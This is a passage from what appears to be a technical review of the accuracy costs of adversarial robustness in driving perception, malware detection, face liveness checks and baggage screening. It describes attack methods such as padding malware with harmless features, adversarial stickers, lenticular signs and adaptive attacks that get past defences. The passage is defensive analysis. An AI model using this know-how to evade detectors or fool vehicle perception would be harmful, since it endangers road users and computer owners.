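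A hiding attack can still fail as the car's distance from the sign changes. When the researchers attacked an academic model they had full knowledge of, one method worked in every image taken from 25 to 30 metres away, but in only 10% of those taken from 5 to 10 metres. It averaged 56.8% success over all distances. By the team's formula, the method would hide a stop sign from a car with memory only 6.6% of the time.

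*Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection* (D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern on a small test vehicle. Large printed patches lowered the detector's confidence in a stop sign by 0.32 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1 at 30 cm, but by only about 0.01 or less at 90 cm. Part of the effect came from covering the sign, since a plain black square lowered confidence more than any of the designed patches at 60 cm. With either pattern, a car with sign memory might store the real sign at a distance where the attack is weak.

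However, memory can't fully explain the results on commercial cars. The vulnerable car remembered stop signs, while the other car that recognized them resisted all six attacks without such memory.

Memory also affects which kind of accuracy a car can give up. Suppose a car has five independent opportunities to read each sign, and robust training lowers its chance of recognizing a real sign from 90% to 80% each time. It still misses only about one sign in 3,100. But if training raises the chance of mistaking some other object for a sign from 0.1% to 1.1% each time, the car stores a false sign for 5.4% of such objects instead of 0.5%. On these assumptions, losing one point of specificity does more damage than losing ten points of sensitivity.

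### What defences cost

Tests on driving software show that a defence can work well at one distance and badly at another. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the model that OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system, uses to estimate the distance to the car ahead. They digitally altered the part of each frame that showed that car in recorded driving videos.

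The table shows the average error in metres. A positive error means the car ahead seems farther away than it is, and a negative error means it seems closer. The attack is a strong step-by-step search, while the noise is random.

| Defence | Under attack, car 0–20 m ahead | With random noise, car 60–80 m ahead | Added time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.45 | 0.14 | None |
| Blurring | 25.57 | −1.89 | About 0.02 s |
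| Random resizing and similar changes | 5.04 | −24.18 | About 0.02 s |
| Adversarial training on mixed attacks | 5.84 | −43.04 | None |
| Repair with an image generator | 4.98 | −5.27 | 1–2 s |

An average attack on an undefended model would make a car 15 metres ahead seem almost 50 metres away. Adversarial training on a mixture of attacks reduced that error by more than four fifths. But with random noise, the adversarially trained model would estimate that a car 70 metres ahead was only 27 metres away, which could cause needless braking.

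The 43-metre error under mild noise may be a problem with one model or measurement rather than an unavoidable cost of robust training. At 60 to 80 metres, the same model's average error was below 1.5 metres under three deliberate attacks. A model trained on only the step-by-step attack had average errors of 0.10 metres or less under the same noise at every distance. Chen and colleagues suggest that the training improved short-range estimates at the expense of long-range ones, but that explanation doesn't fit all their results.

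The study also doesn't report how the adversarially trained models performed on unaltered video, so it can't show how much clean accuracy they lost. Their performance on video with random noise is only a rough substitute.

Repairing each image takes far too long for a moving car. At 100 km/h, a car would travel 28 to 56 metres before the software finished repairing one image.

Other defences process the image more lightly. Joshi and colleagues combined coarser colours, slight blurring and less confident predictions with a choice between two cameras and a vote over several images. This lowered the attack success rate from 37.4% to 18.2%, and from 42.1% to 26.4% against attackers who knew about the defence.

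The researchers had to keep the image processing mild to preserve performance on clean images. Stronger colour reduction lowered it by about 5%, and stronger blurring made the text on signs harder to read. They also ran the system on data-centre graphics processors, so its delay of 16.6 milliseconds per pair of images may differ in a car.

Joshi and colleagues say that fewer than 20% of attacks should succeed for Level 4 automation, in which a car drives itself under certain conditions without needing a human to take over. The 20% figure seems to be their own target, because the standard definitions of automation levels describe how the car and driver divide the work and set no maximum attack success rate.

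#### Defences on vehicle hardware

*AdROD* (2026) describes a defence for systems that detect objects on the road and reports tests on a small computer designed for robots and vehicles. On unaltered images, one version was about as accurate as the undefended detector and more accurate than adversarially trained ones. A version that ran several models on every image took about 185 milliseconds per image. A faster version averaged 72 milliseconds, which met a deadline of 100 milliseconds, though some images may take longer. The accuracy comparison on unaltered images left out the faster version because it needs video and the test used separate photographs.

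Certified defences against stickers need more computation because they have to check many versions of each image. One of them, PatchCleanser, covers different parts of the image with masks and compares the classifier's predictions. If the masks are large enough, at least one hides the whole sticker, wherever it is. If the classifier is correct under every pair of masks, this proves that no sticker up to a certain size would change the result.

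Traffic signs are difficult for this method because a mask can also hide the number that distinguishes a 30 km/h limit from an 80 km/h one. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports training classifiers on signs partly covered by the same masks. On German traffic signs, this raised the share of signs with a proof of robustness from 1.7–4.8% to 53.5–60.0%, depending on the network. Accuracy on images with actual adversarial patches rose from about 74% to 80.9–85.7%.

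Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, needs protection just as cameras do. Attackers can alter its readings so that software mislabels parts of a scene. *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation* (2025) describes a method that cleans the readings before the software labels them. The researchers tried it on a demonstration vehicle with an onboard computer, using data from a 20-minute drive through a city. The method recovered much of the lost accuracy, but the drive was too short to show how often it would cause a rare, dangerous error.

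A test of labels or distances also can't show what the car would do next. *AD²* (2026) reports tests in a driving simulator, where each steering or braking decision affects what the camera records next. Altering only some of the images made the simulated car drive significantly worse. The researchers built an attack detector that could trigger a switch to a safe driving mode, but they tested it only against attackers who didn't know about it.

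### What safety standards ask for

Three standards cover different parts of this problem, and none sets a minimum robust accuracy or a maximum attack success rate.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough, such as a camera that can't read a sign in low sun. Developers have to look for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, test the system under them and show that the risk left after all safeguards is acceptable. The standard helps them set criteria for acceptable risk but gives no universal figure. Its scope excludes cyberattacks, so a developer could follow it without testing any adversarial examples.

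ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies specifically to AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it work out what the AI has to do for the vehicle to be safe, choose suitable training and test data, check the results and monitor the system in use. Robustness is one of the properties they may need to demonstrate. They decide how much robustness a particular function needs and have to justify that decision in a safety argument.

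UN Regulation 155 covers deliberate attacks. To get a vehicle type approved, a manufacturer must run a cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to the vehicle, take proportionate precautions and test whether they work. It must also monitor for attacks and respond to them after the vehicle goes on sale. The regulation's examples of threats mostly involve servers, communications, software updates and vehicle data. A manufacturer could include altered road signs in its risk assessment, but the regulation doesn't specify how many altered signs a car must read correctly.

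A car could therefore meet the 90% rule for speed limits and pass cybersecurity approval without its manufacturer publishing a robust accuracy figure. This leaves manufacturers free to set different requirements for a speed warning and an automatic brake, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether those requirements are sensible.

### How likely are attacks on the road?

Researchers have fooled production cars in tests, but there seem to be no confirmed reports of a criminal using an adversarial example against a car on a public road. Someone who wants to cause a crash has easier options, such as removing or covering a stop sign, which would also affect human drivers. An adversarial sticker would appeal mainly to an attacker who wanted to target automated cars without other drivers noticing.

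A single sticker on a road sign could affect many vehicles, however. The attacker needs no access to any car's computer, and the sticker stays in place until someone removes it. If thousands of cars of a vulnerable model passed the sign, one attack could cause thousands of errors. The number of altered signs is therefore a poor guide to the number of altered images that cars would encounter.

The break-even formula roughly estimates how common attacks would have to be to justify a loss of accuracy. Suppose a robust model's accuracy is 3 percentage points lower on ordinary signs but 50 points higher on altered ones. If all errors are equally serious, as they might be for a speed warning, the robust model is better overall only if attackers have altered more than 5.7% of the signs that cars encounter. If an error on an altered sign is 100 times as serious as one on an ordinary sign, the threshold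 falls to 0.06%, or about one sign in 1,700.

Dirt, graffiti and plants already obscure some signs. In Joshi and colleagues' tests, dirt on the lens, graffiti and vegetation caused errors in 31.2% of cases, close to the 34.7% for artificial patches. A defence against attacks that also reduced these everyday errors could be worth using even if attacks were very rare.

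## How much accuracy can security systems give up?

Security systems can usually tolerate a smaller increase in false alarms than in missed attacks. Nearly all the files, faces and bags they check are harmless, so even a very small false-positive rate (the share of harmless inputs flagged) can produce many false alarms. However, antivirus software, face recognition and baggage scanners are certain to face people who try to deceive them, whereas nobody seems to have confirmed an adversarial attack on a diagnostic system or a car outside research.

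Suppose an antivirus service checks 10 million files a day, of which 10,000 are malicious. If robust training raises the false-positive rate by 0.1 percentage points, the service produces 9,990 more false alarms a day, about one for every malicious file. If robust training instead lowers sensitivity by 3 percentage points, the service misses 300 more malicious files a day.

### Base rates and false alarms

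The share of inputs that are malicious is called the base rate. If p is the base rate, S the sensitivity and F the false-positive rate, then

share of alarms that are real = p × S / (p × S + (1 − p) × F)

The table applies this formula to the antivirus service, assuming a sensitivity of 95%.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 999 | 90% |
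| 0.1% | 9,990 | 49% |
| 0.2% | 19,980 | 32% |
| 1% | 99,900 | 9% |

Catching more malicious files hardly raises the false-positive rate that a service can tolerate. If the operator wants at least half of all alarms to be real, that rate can be at most 0.095% at a sensitivity of 95%, and at most 0.100% at a sensitivity of 100%. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) made this argument about software that detects break-ins on computer networks. He concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, false alarms limit such systems more than missed attacks do.

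People tend to overlook the base rate, which here is the share of traffic that is an attack. A lecture from the University of Texas at Austin's *Intrusion Detection* gives the example of a detector that correctly classifies 90% of attacks and 90% of normal traffic. If 1% of traffic is an attack, about 92% of its alarms are false. The lecture warns that frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore a system or switch it off. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that an operator who acts on every alarm wastes money, while one who ignores them makes the system useless.

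The low base rate also limits how much accuracy a robust model can lose before it makes more errors than a standard one. Even if attackers disguise every malicious file, they alter only 0.1% of the files the antivirus service checks. Suppose a robust model stops all these attacks and the standard model stops none. The robust model would still make fewer errors overall only if it lost less than about 0.1 points of accuracy on other files. If missing a malicious file is as bad as 100 false alarms, the acceptable loss rises to about 10 points. But a 10-point rise in the false-positive rate would mean almost a million more false alarms a day. The formula gives each one little weight, although no team of analysts could check them all.

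### Monotonic malware classifiers

Attackers routinely test malware against the products meant to stop it. In a 2019 post, Microsoft describes how attackers build a new version, try it on antivirus software offline and adjust it until the software no longer detects it. Some criminals sell this as a service.

Attackers commonly add harmless content to avoid detection. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, trace this tactic to spammers who, more than twenty years ago, could get past filters by including words common in legitimate email. This works because many classifiers let signs of harmless software cancel out signs of malicious software.

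Suppose a detector adds 3 points to a program's score for changing system files and 2 points for hiding its code. It subtracts 1 point for each feature typical of ordinary software, and flags any program that scores at least 4. A malicious program that does both scores 5. If its author adds two ordinary features, the score drops to 3 and the detector no longer flags it.

A monotonic classifier never subtracts points for added content. If x and x′ list the features of two files, the rule is

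if x ≤ x′ for every feature, then f(x) ≤ f(x′)

where f is the malware score. In the example, the program would still score at least 5 whatever its author added.

Robustness tests on images set a perturbation budget, a limit on the size of the change, because a person might notice a large one. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, point out that a victim doesn't look at a program's contents, so the attacker can change as much as they like, provided the malware still works. A monotonic classifier that detects a malicious file will still detect it after any number of additions, even if the attacker knows every parameter.

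The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who removes suspicious features, and it doesn't help with malware that the classifier already missed. Herzog and colleagues also note that it doesn't prevent data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the files the classifier learns from.

#### Choosing features

The guarantee holds only if an attacker can't easily lower any of the features. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) examined 13 categories of features that earlier researchers had used to detect Windows malware, and kept eight. It kept file operations, for example, because ransomware has to read and write files, but dropped network addresses because an attacker can easily switch servers.

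A classifier can still use some signs of harmless software if researchers record their absence instead of their presence. A digital signature from a well-known company suggests that a program is safe, so Incer and colleagues counted a missing signature as suspicious. An attacker can easily remove a signature, but that makes the program score as more suspicious, and obtaining a signature should be hard.

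That assumption can fail. Microsoft reports that attackers have impersonated real businesses to get trusted certificates for signing malware. Its own monotonic models don't use certificates. Incer and colleagues counted only signers that had signed at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones in their training data, then checked the list by hand. This would exclude a newly created fake business, but not someone who had stolen the signing key of a company on the list.

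Gimenez and colleagues show that a monotonic classifier may be no more robust than an ordinary one if attackers can easily lower the values of its features. EMBER, a widely used feature set, includes proportions, such as how often a certain byte occurs in a file's readable text. An attacker can lower a proportion by adding other text, without removing anything. Using these features, a monotonic version of gradient-boosted trees (a classifier that adds up the results of many small decision trees) resisted eight attacks on 73.5% of malware samples, slightly less than the 75.0% for the ordinary version. With 40 features that the researchers chose because they are hard to lower, the monotonic version resisted every attack.

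### The cost in detection

Incer and colleagues trained a monotonic classifier and an ordinary one on past scans of Windows programs, then tested both on the scans that came next. Over five test periods, the monotonic classifier detected an average of 61.9% of malware and the ordinary one 74.6%, both with false-positive rates of about 1%. The researchers call this difference of roughly 13 percentage points the cost of security. The antivirus service with 10,000 malicious files a day would miss 1,270 more of them with the monotonic classifier.

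The difference ranged from 8 to 20 points depending on the period, and part of it came from features that the monotonic classifier could not use. It also shrank as the classifiers aged. A monotonic classifier trained in March 2013 was initially 11 points behind its ordinary counterpart, but only 2 points behind on scans from June 2014, when both detected fewer than half of malicious programs. Their false-positive rates also rose, from about 1% to more than 9% on scans from February 2014. Failing to retrain a classifier can therefore reduce its accuracy more than making it monotonic.

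A false-positive rate of 1% is already too high for a service that checks 10 million files a day, but a stricter limit reduces detection. Incer and colleagues' monotonic classifiers detected about 56% of malware at a false-positive rate of 0.56%, but only 37% at 0.24%. Even at the lower rate, the service would raise 24,000 false alarms a day.

#### Results from other kinds of malware

Herzog and colleagues compared ordinary and monotonic detectors on 224,965 Android apps from Google's app store. They trained the detectors on apps from 2021 and tested them on apps from mid-2022 to the end of 2024, retraining them every month. They measured performance by F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are real. A perfect detector has an F1 of 100%. The attacker knew the detector and could add up to 100 pieces of harmless code to each malicious app.

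| Type of detector | F1, ordinary | F1, monotonic | Detected malware that evades the ordinary version | Detected malware that evades the monotonic version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5% | 23.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 38.1% | 23.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Neural network | 37.5% | 13.1% | 100% | 0% |
| MalSets, the researchers' own design | 48.1% | 38.4% | 96.5% | 0% |

Making a detector monotonic reduced its F1 by between a fifth and two thirds. These scores come from data in which about 10% of apps were malicious. If malicious apps were rarer, a larger share of the alarms would be false and F1 would fall.

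Monotonic detectors lose accuracy because a harmless app sometimes has all the features of a malicious one. The detector must then give the harmless app at least as high a score, so it can't flag the malicious app without flagging both. Herzog and colleagues found this problem for 32% of malware with a fixed list of 10,000 features, but only 3% with every feature. MalSets can use features that first appear after training, because it converts the text of each feature into numbers instead of looking it up in a list. It then keeps only the strongest value for each kind of evidence, so adding harmless features can't lower that value.

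Monthly retraining reduces the advantage of a monotonic detector. When analysts labelled some of the disguised apps and the ordinary version of MalSets learned from them, disguise let only 24.5% of the malware it would otherwise detect evade it. Its F1 under attack was 36.7%, just behind the monotonic version's 38.4%. The ordinary version's F1 fell to 30.3% if the attacker also kept analysts from choosing the disguised apps for labelling. An operator with good analysts and careless attackers might prefer the ordinary version, which is almost 10 points better when nobody attacks.

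The loss of accuracy can also be much smaller on easier data. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports an average accuracy of 99% for monotonic classifiers on a small collection of PDF files, with a false-positive rate below 2%. A rate of 2% would still produce almost 200,000 false alarms among 10 million files.

Gimenez and colleagues prove that any detector with this kind of guarantee is equivalent to a monotonic classifier applied to suitably transformed features. Better features might therefore reduce the loss of accuracy, but they are hard to find. On their 40 hard-to-lower features, monotonic boosted trees had an AUC of 76.2%, compared with 92.3% for ordinary boosted trees. A random forest, another method that combines decision trees, had no guarantee but reached 94.6% and resisted the attacks on 98.5% of samples. AUC gives weight to false-positive rates of 10% or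 50%, which no antivirus service could tolerate, so it is a poor guide to performance at a rate of 0.1%.

### Running both kinds of classifier

An operator can avoid much of the loss in detection by running an ordinary classifier alongside a monotonic one and flagging any file that either flags. Incer and colleagues combined an ordinary classifier that detected 69% of malware with a monotonic one that detected 56%. Together they detected 73%, close to the 74% that an ordinary classifier detected when used alone. Attackers may still be able to hide the 17% that only the ordinary classifier caught, but adding content to a file won't get it past the monotonic one.

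The combination also raises a false alarm whenever either classifier does, so both need stricter thresholds. The pair that detected 73% of malware had a false-positive rate of 1.10%. Making the ordinary classifier's threshold stricter lowered the false-positive rate to 0.94% and detection to 71%. Among 10 million files, the less strict pair would find 220 more malicious files and raise about 16,000 more false alarms, or 73 for each additional detection.

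Microsoft uses monotonic classifiers in this supporting role. It added the first ones to the cloud service behind its Defender antivirus software in late 2018, and had three by the time of its 2019 post. Microsoft acknowledges that they detect less malware overall than its ordinary classifiers, and it runs both kinds and combines the results for that reason. Each month, one of the three blocked malware that nothing else had caught, on an average of 200,000 devices.

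This is good evidence that monotonic classifiers are useful in a commercial product, but it comes from the company that sells the product. Microsoft gives no false-positive rate, and without the total number of attacked devices, it's unclear what share 200,000 is. There seem to be no newer public figures.

### Face recognition and fake faces

Someone can try to fool a face recognition system by holding up a photograph or wearing a mask. The ISO/IEC 30107 standards call this a presentation attack. An attacker might want to get into another person's bank account or enter a casino without being recognized. Many systems include a separate classifier to stop such attacks by judging whether the face in front of the camera is real.

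ISO/IEC 30107-3, which covers testing, measures two kinds of error:

- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of fakes that the classifier accepts as genuine.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users whom it rejects as fake.

A stricter threshold lowers APCER and raises BPCER, so a vendor can get a low rate on either measure by letting the other rise. For example, a classifier that rejects everyone has an APCER of zero and a BPCER of 100%.

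The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says it tests such classifiers to check developers' claims about what their software can detect. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers on nine types of attack. They fixed one error rate at 1% and measured the other so that the results could be compared (Biometric Update, *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation*).

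Several developers' algorithms detected printed photographs, replayed videos and flexible silicone masks well, but every algorithm often missed some other types of attack. ID R&D's algorithm accepted almost no printed photographs or replayed videos, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D claims leadership among 'extremely accurate' leaders in NIST PAD test*. Silicone masks were harder to detect. Biometric Update's *Alice gets high scores for PAD face biometric ID verification* reports that only three algorithms rejected fewer than 5% of genuine users in that test, and gives 5% as the limit for practical use.

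These results may be too favourable, because all the types of attack were publicly known and developers could have prepared for them. Ngan and colleagues also used stored images, so an attacker couldn't try again with a better mask. The face recognition company IntelliVision got into trouble with US regulators for claiming that its software couldn't be fooled. Such a claim would need evidence for every kind of attack.

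#### Fakes accepted and users rejected

The US Department of Homeland Security has tested complete systems with people using them. Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation* reports that ID R&D's system accepted no fakes in an earlier round of testing. It kept rejections of genuine users within the 3% limit on two Android phones but not on an iPhone. Whether the same software rejects too many genuine users can therefore depend on the device.

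The latest round covered 18 systems. Six were active, meaning the user has to do something for the camera, and 12 were passive. Of the passive systems, eight met the standard for rejected users, but only one met the standard for accepted fakes, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. The table shows that system and two of the active ones.

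| System | Fakes accepted (APCER) | Genuine users rejected (BPCER) |
|---|---|---|
| Paravision, passive | 1.7% | Below 0.5% |
| Idemia, active | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Unnamed, active | 0% | About 6% |

Paravision's system did better than Idemia's on both measures, so a buyer doesn't always have to choose between security and convenience. Choosing between Paravision's system and the unnamed one is harder. Suppose 10,000 people try to open a bank account and 100 of them use a fake face. Paravision's system would accept about two fakes and reject up to 50 genuine customers. The unnamed system would accept no fakes but reject almost 600 genuine customers. It would be the better choice only if accepting one fake did more harm than rejecting about 320 genuine customers.

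That could well be true for a bank account, because a rejected customer can usually try again or show identification to an employee, while an impostor could steal thousands of dollars. But attackers can try again too. If each attempt has an independent 1.7% chance of success, ten attempts have a 16% chance. A system that allows unlimited retries to spare customers inconvenience may lose much of its security.

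### X-ray baggage screening

In baggage screening, software marks possible weapons and other prohibited items on an X-ray image, and a human operator usually decides whether to search the bag. An attacker can't change the image directly, but can choose what else goes into the bag.

*X-Adv* (2023) shows that specially designed physical objects can confuse these detectors. On a test set containing such objects, a detector's mean average precision for prohibited items fell by as much as 60%. This measure reflects both how many items a detector finds and how many of its detections are correct. Adding more of the specially designed objects made the prohibited items harder to recognize.

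This result measures the detector alone. An operator may still recognize the item, or may find the unfamiliar object suspicious enough to search the bag. If an attack made the software miss 60% of weapons and operators independently spotted 80% of those, together they would miss 12%. But their errors are unlikely to be independent. Operators who have learned to trust the software may look less carefully at bags it doesn't mark, and clutter could hide an item from both the software and the operator. To measure how much protection operators add, researchers would have to test them using the software on bags altered to fool it.

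As in medical triage, a larger loss of sensitivity is acceptable if a person still inspects every image than if the software clears bags by itself.

False alarms are easier to tolerate in baggage screening than in malware detection, because staff can open the bag and check. But at an airport that screens 100,000 bags a day, raising the false alarm rate by 1 percentage point means about 1,000 more searches. At five minutes each, those searches add about 83 hours of work every day and make passengers wait longer.

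### Who bears the loss

The table compares what 1 extra percentage point of false alarms would mean in each case, using made-up but plausible daily volumes.

| System | Additional false alarms a day | Who bears them | Who is harmed by a missed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antivirus, 10 million files | 99,900 | Analysts, users and makers of blocked software | Owners of infected computers |
| Face recognition, 100,000 checks | About 1,000 | Rejected users and support staff | The person impersonated, or the bank |
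| Baggage screening, 100,000 bags | About 1,000 | Passengers and security staff | Passengers and crew |

Antivirus software can tolerate the smallest increase in false alarms, because it checks so many files and may block a program before anyone looks at it. A false alarm on a widely used program could stop work at thousands of companies at once. It can give up more sensitivity, provided other classifiers catch much of what the robust one misses. Losing 13 points of sensitivity would be serious for a monotonic classifier working alone, but does little harm when the classifier only adds detections to those of an ordinary one.

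Face recognition can tolerate a false alarm rate of a few percent if wrongly rejected users have another way to prove who they are. Without one, a person could lose access to their bank account or welfare payments. Buyers should also check the rejection rates by race and sex that Ngan and colleagues report.

The organization that chooses the threshold often bears only part of the harm from the system's errors. An antivirus company receives the complaints when it blocks harmless software, but its customers suffer most of the harm when it misses an infection. This gives the company a reason to keep false alarms low even when its customers would accept more of them for better protection. A bank that must refund fraud victims has the opposite incentive, because it pays for the fakes it accepts while its customers put up with most of the false rejections.

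## Why can a partly robust classifier still be insufficient?

An operator may be able to tolerate the accuracy lost to robust training and still not get enough protection. The robust classifiers discussed so far are only partly robust, because they resist only some kinds of attack, or attacks on only some inputs. For example, the most robust CIFAR-10 models correctly classify about 75% of images under a standard set of attacks. Real attackers often have more freedom than that test allows, although some have less.

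### Attackers choose their inputs

Robust accuracy is an average over test images that someone else picked. If each input withstands attack with probability a, and an attacker can pick among n independent inputs, then

chance that at least one input fails = 1 − aⁿ

With a robust accuracy of 75% and ten inputs, the chance is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%.

| Robust accuracy | 1 input | 10 inputs | 100 inputs |
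|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 94% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If an attacker can try ten different inputs and errors on them are independent, a model needs a robust accuracy of about 99.9% to keep the chance of at least one error below 1%. That is far above any robust accuracy on the image leaderboards.

Most classifiers always give the same answer to the same input. An attacker who has a copy of the model can therefore test ten attempts on it privately and submit only one that works, so the operator never sees the failures.

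The formula overstates the danger when the inputs resemble each other. Suppose a model stops every attack on half of its classes and half of the attacks on the rest, for a robust accuracy of 75%. An attacker with ten images from one randomly assigned class has about a 50% chance of finding a failure, because half of the classes have no weak images. If the attacker can choose a weak class, the chance rises to 99.9%. Trying the same altered image ten times is no better than trying it once, unless the model or the camera adds randomness.

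Some attackers can't choose their target. Someone who wants to hide a particular patient's tumour has to alter that patient's scan, so the average of 75% is a reasonable first guess at the chance of stopping them. But a fraudster who wants to get into any bank account can look for the customer who is easiest to impersonate.

### Attacks outside the tested threat model

Adversarial training protects a model mainly against the kinds of change used in training, and many harmless-looking changes fall outside that range. For example, a person would barely notice if a photograph moved sideways by one pixel, but the shift can turn a pixel on a sharp edge from black to white, which is about 32 times the change that a budget of 8/255 permits.

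#### Signs that were never traffic signs

*DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018) gave an early example from driving. Earlier attacks had altered real traffic signs. The researchers also started from pictures that weren't traffic signs, reasoning that streets are full of logos and advertisements and that a sign classifier has to give some answer to any picture it receives.

Researchers altered 22 images of real signs, seven familiar logos, and three blank coloured discs on which the attack could fill in shapes such as a heart or a star. For each picture, they tried to make the classifier report specific traffic signs chosen at random. They then repeated the attacks on a network trained on altered traffic signs.

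| Starting picture | Attacks that succeed, undefended network | Attacks that succeed, adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Real traffic sign | 54.34% | 2.53% |
| Logo | 85.71% | 11.42% |
| Blank disc with a shape | 29.44% | 6.67% |

Training on altered traffic signs stopped 95% of the previously successful attacks that started from real signs, but only 87% of those that started from logos and 77% of those that used blank discs. A developer who tested only altered traffic signs would report that about one attack in 40 succeeds, although attacks starting from logos would succeed about one time in nine.

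The result also supports the defence, since training on altered signs considerably protected the network against a kind of picture it had never seen. However, the training used a one-step attack, which can leave a network open to longer searches, as with the fast training methods described earlier. All three rates for the defended network may therefore be too low.

Adversarial training did nothing against another attack in the same study. Sitawarin and colleagues printed signs behind a sheet of small lenses, like the postcards that change when tilted. From one height a sign showed a speed limit of 60, and from another it showed "no passing". This is dangerous because the driver and the car's camera see different signs. The classifier correctly read whatever the camera saw, so there was no error for robust training to prevent.

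This attack looks hard to use on a road. The lenses in the study work only when the driver's and camera's lines of sight differ by at least 12.5 degrees. If the sign is level with the driver's eyes and the camera is 50 cm lower, that happens only within about 2.3 metres of the sign. The researchers took their pictures indoors from 1.9 metres away.

#### Unforeseen attacks on robust models

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) found that the defences it tested gave little protection against attacks that weren't used in training. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) assessed 706 robust models against six unfamiliar attacks, including larger pixel changes, recolouring and slight geometric distortion.

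Under the unfamiliar attacks, robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 percentage points for CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, 42 points for CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ2 changes, and 22 points for ImageNet models. Part of these drops reflects larger changes of the familiar kind, but resistance to small pixel changes also poorly predicted resistance to recolouring or distortion.

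The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first on the ordinary robustness test scored 70.7% on that test and 35.8% under the unfamiliar attacks. A model in 70th place scored 53.8% and 46.2%. A buyer worried about unforeseen attacks might therefore do better with the lower-ranked model. However, Li and colleagues didn't design a separate attack for each model, so some of the unexpectedly good scores could come from gradient masking.

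Xie, He and Fang (2026), in *TaFD*, found that when a classifier is trained against several attacks at once, protection against one kind of change can reduce protection against another. They trained networks on seven attacks, two using small pixel changes and five changing colours or lighting. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 for two existing methods and their own, TaFD.

| Training method | Small pixel changes (ℓ∞) | Colour changes | Lightness changes | Average over seven attacks |
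|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMP | 25.5% | 2.9% | 8.7% | 13.3% |
| MNG | 4.7% | 30.3% | 43.6% | 22.6% |
| TaFD | 13.6% | 37.4% | 51.2% | 31.9% |

Resisting colour changes conflicts with resisting pixel changes because a classifier that ignores colour must rely more on other evidence. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an object's colour gives evidence of strength 0.8, its shape gives evidence of strength 0.6, and the classifier must reach a total score of 1. If it weights colour by 0.8 and shape by 0.6, the score is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. A pixel change of ℓ2 size ε can then shift the score by at most ε × √(0.8² + 0.6²) = ε. If the classifier has to ignore colour, it must weight shape by 1.67 to reach the same score, so the same pixel change can shift the score by up to 1.67 × ε, two thirds more than before.

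TaFD reduces the conflict by predicting which kind of attack an image contains and sending the image to a part of the network trained for that kind. Its average of 31.9% still overstates its robustness, because an attacker can pick whichever attack works best. Against that attacker, its robust accuracy is at most 13.6%, the lowest of its seven scores. These networks are fairly small, and larger ones with more training data would probably score higher on every attack.

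In *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, Shua, David and Sharif (2024) write that they know of no defence that protects a model against both small pixel changes and stickers on traffic signs. They used computer searches to redesign the signs, looking for symbols and colours that an adversarially trained classifier could tell apart more easily under attack. This raised robust accuracy by up to 25.18 points on artificial images of seven signs. But the searches produced one set of signs to resist pixel changes and a different set to resist stickers, and a country can use only one set.

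A classifier trained against one kind of attack can still be vulnerable to variations of it. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes networks trained to recognize objects under coloured masks over the image. They performed well with new mask shapes but worse with new mask colours. Training on random masks and two colour schemes gave the best results on unfamiliar masks.

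Ordinary image defects can also strengthen an attack. According to *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), adding random noise to images with adversarial patches caused more errors than the patches alone on every network the researchers attacked. Testers who try attacks and noise only separately will miss this combined effect.

### Stronger attacks than the tested ones

A classifier's measured accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack could lower it, and in this field someone has usually found one. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts the best-known cases. Carlini and Wagner examined ten detection methods and showed that attackers could evade all of them. Another team studied nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, found that seven worked only by obscuring the model's gradients,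 and got around all seven. In a study of thirteen defences published between 2018 and 2020, researchers broke every one.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 30 peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective, while *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) puts the number above 50.

#### How attackers adapt

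Most of these defences had passed their developers' own tests, which used standard attacks. Those attacks often failed because the defence interfered with the search for an effective perturbation. Adaptive attacks get around this interference in several ways.

- If a defence includes a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding pixel values, the attacker replaces that step with a smooth approximation when working out which way to change the image.
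- If a defence makes random changes to each input, the attacker averages over many random versions and looks for a perturbation that works on most of them.
- If a separate detector rejects suspicious images, the attacker searches for an image that fools the classifier and the detector together.

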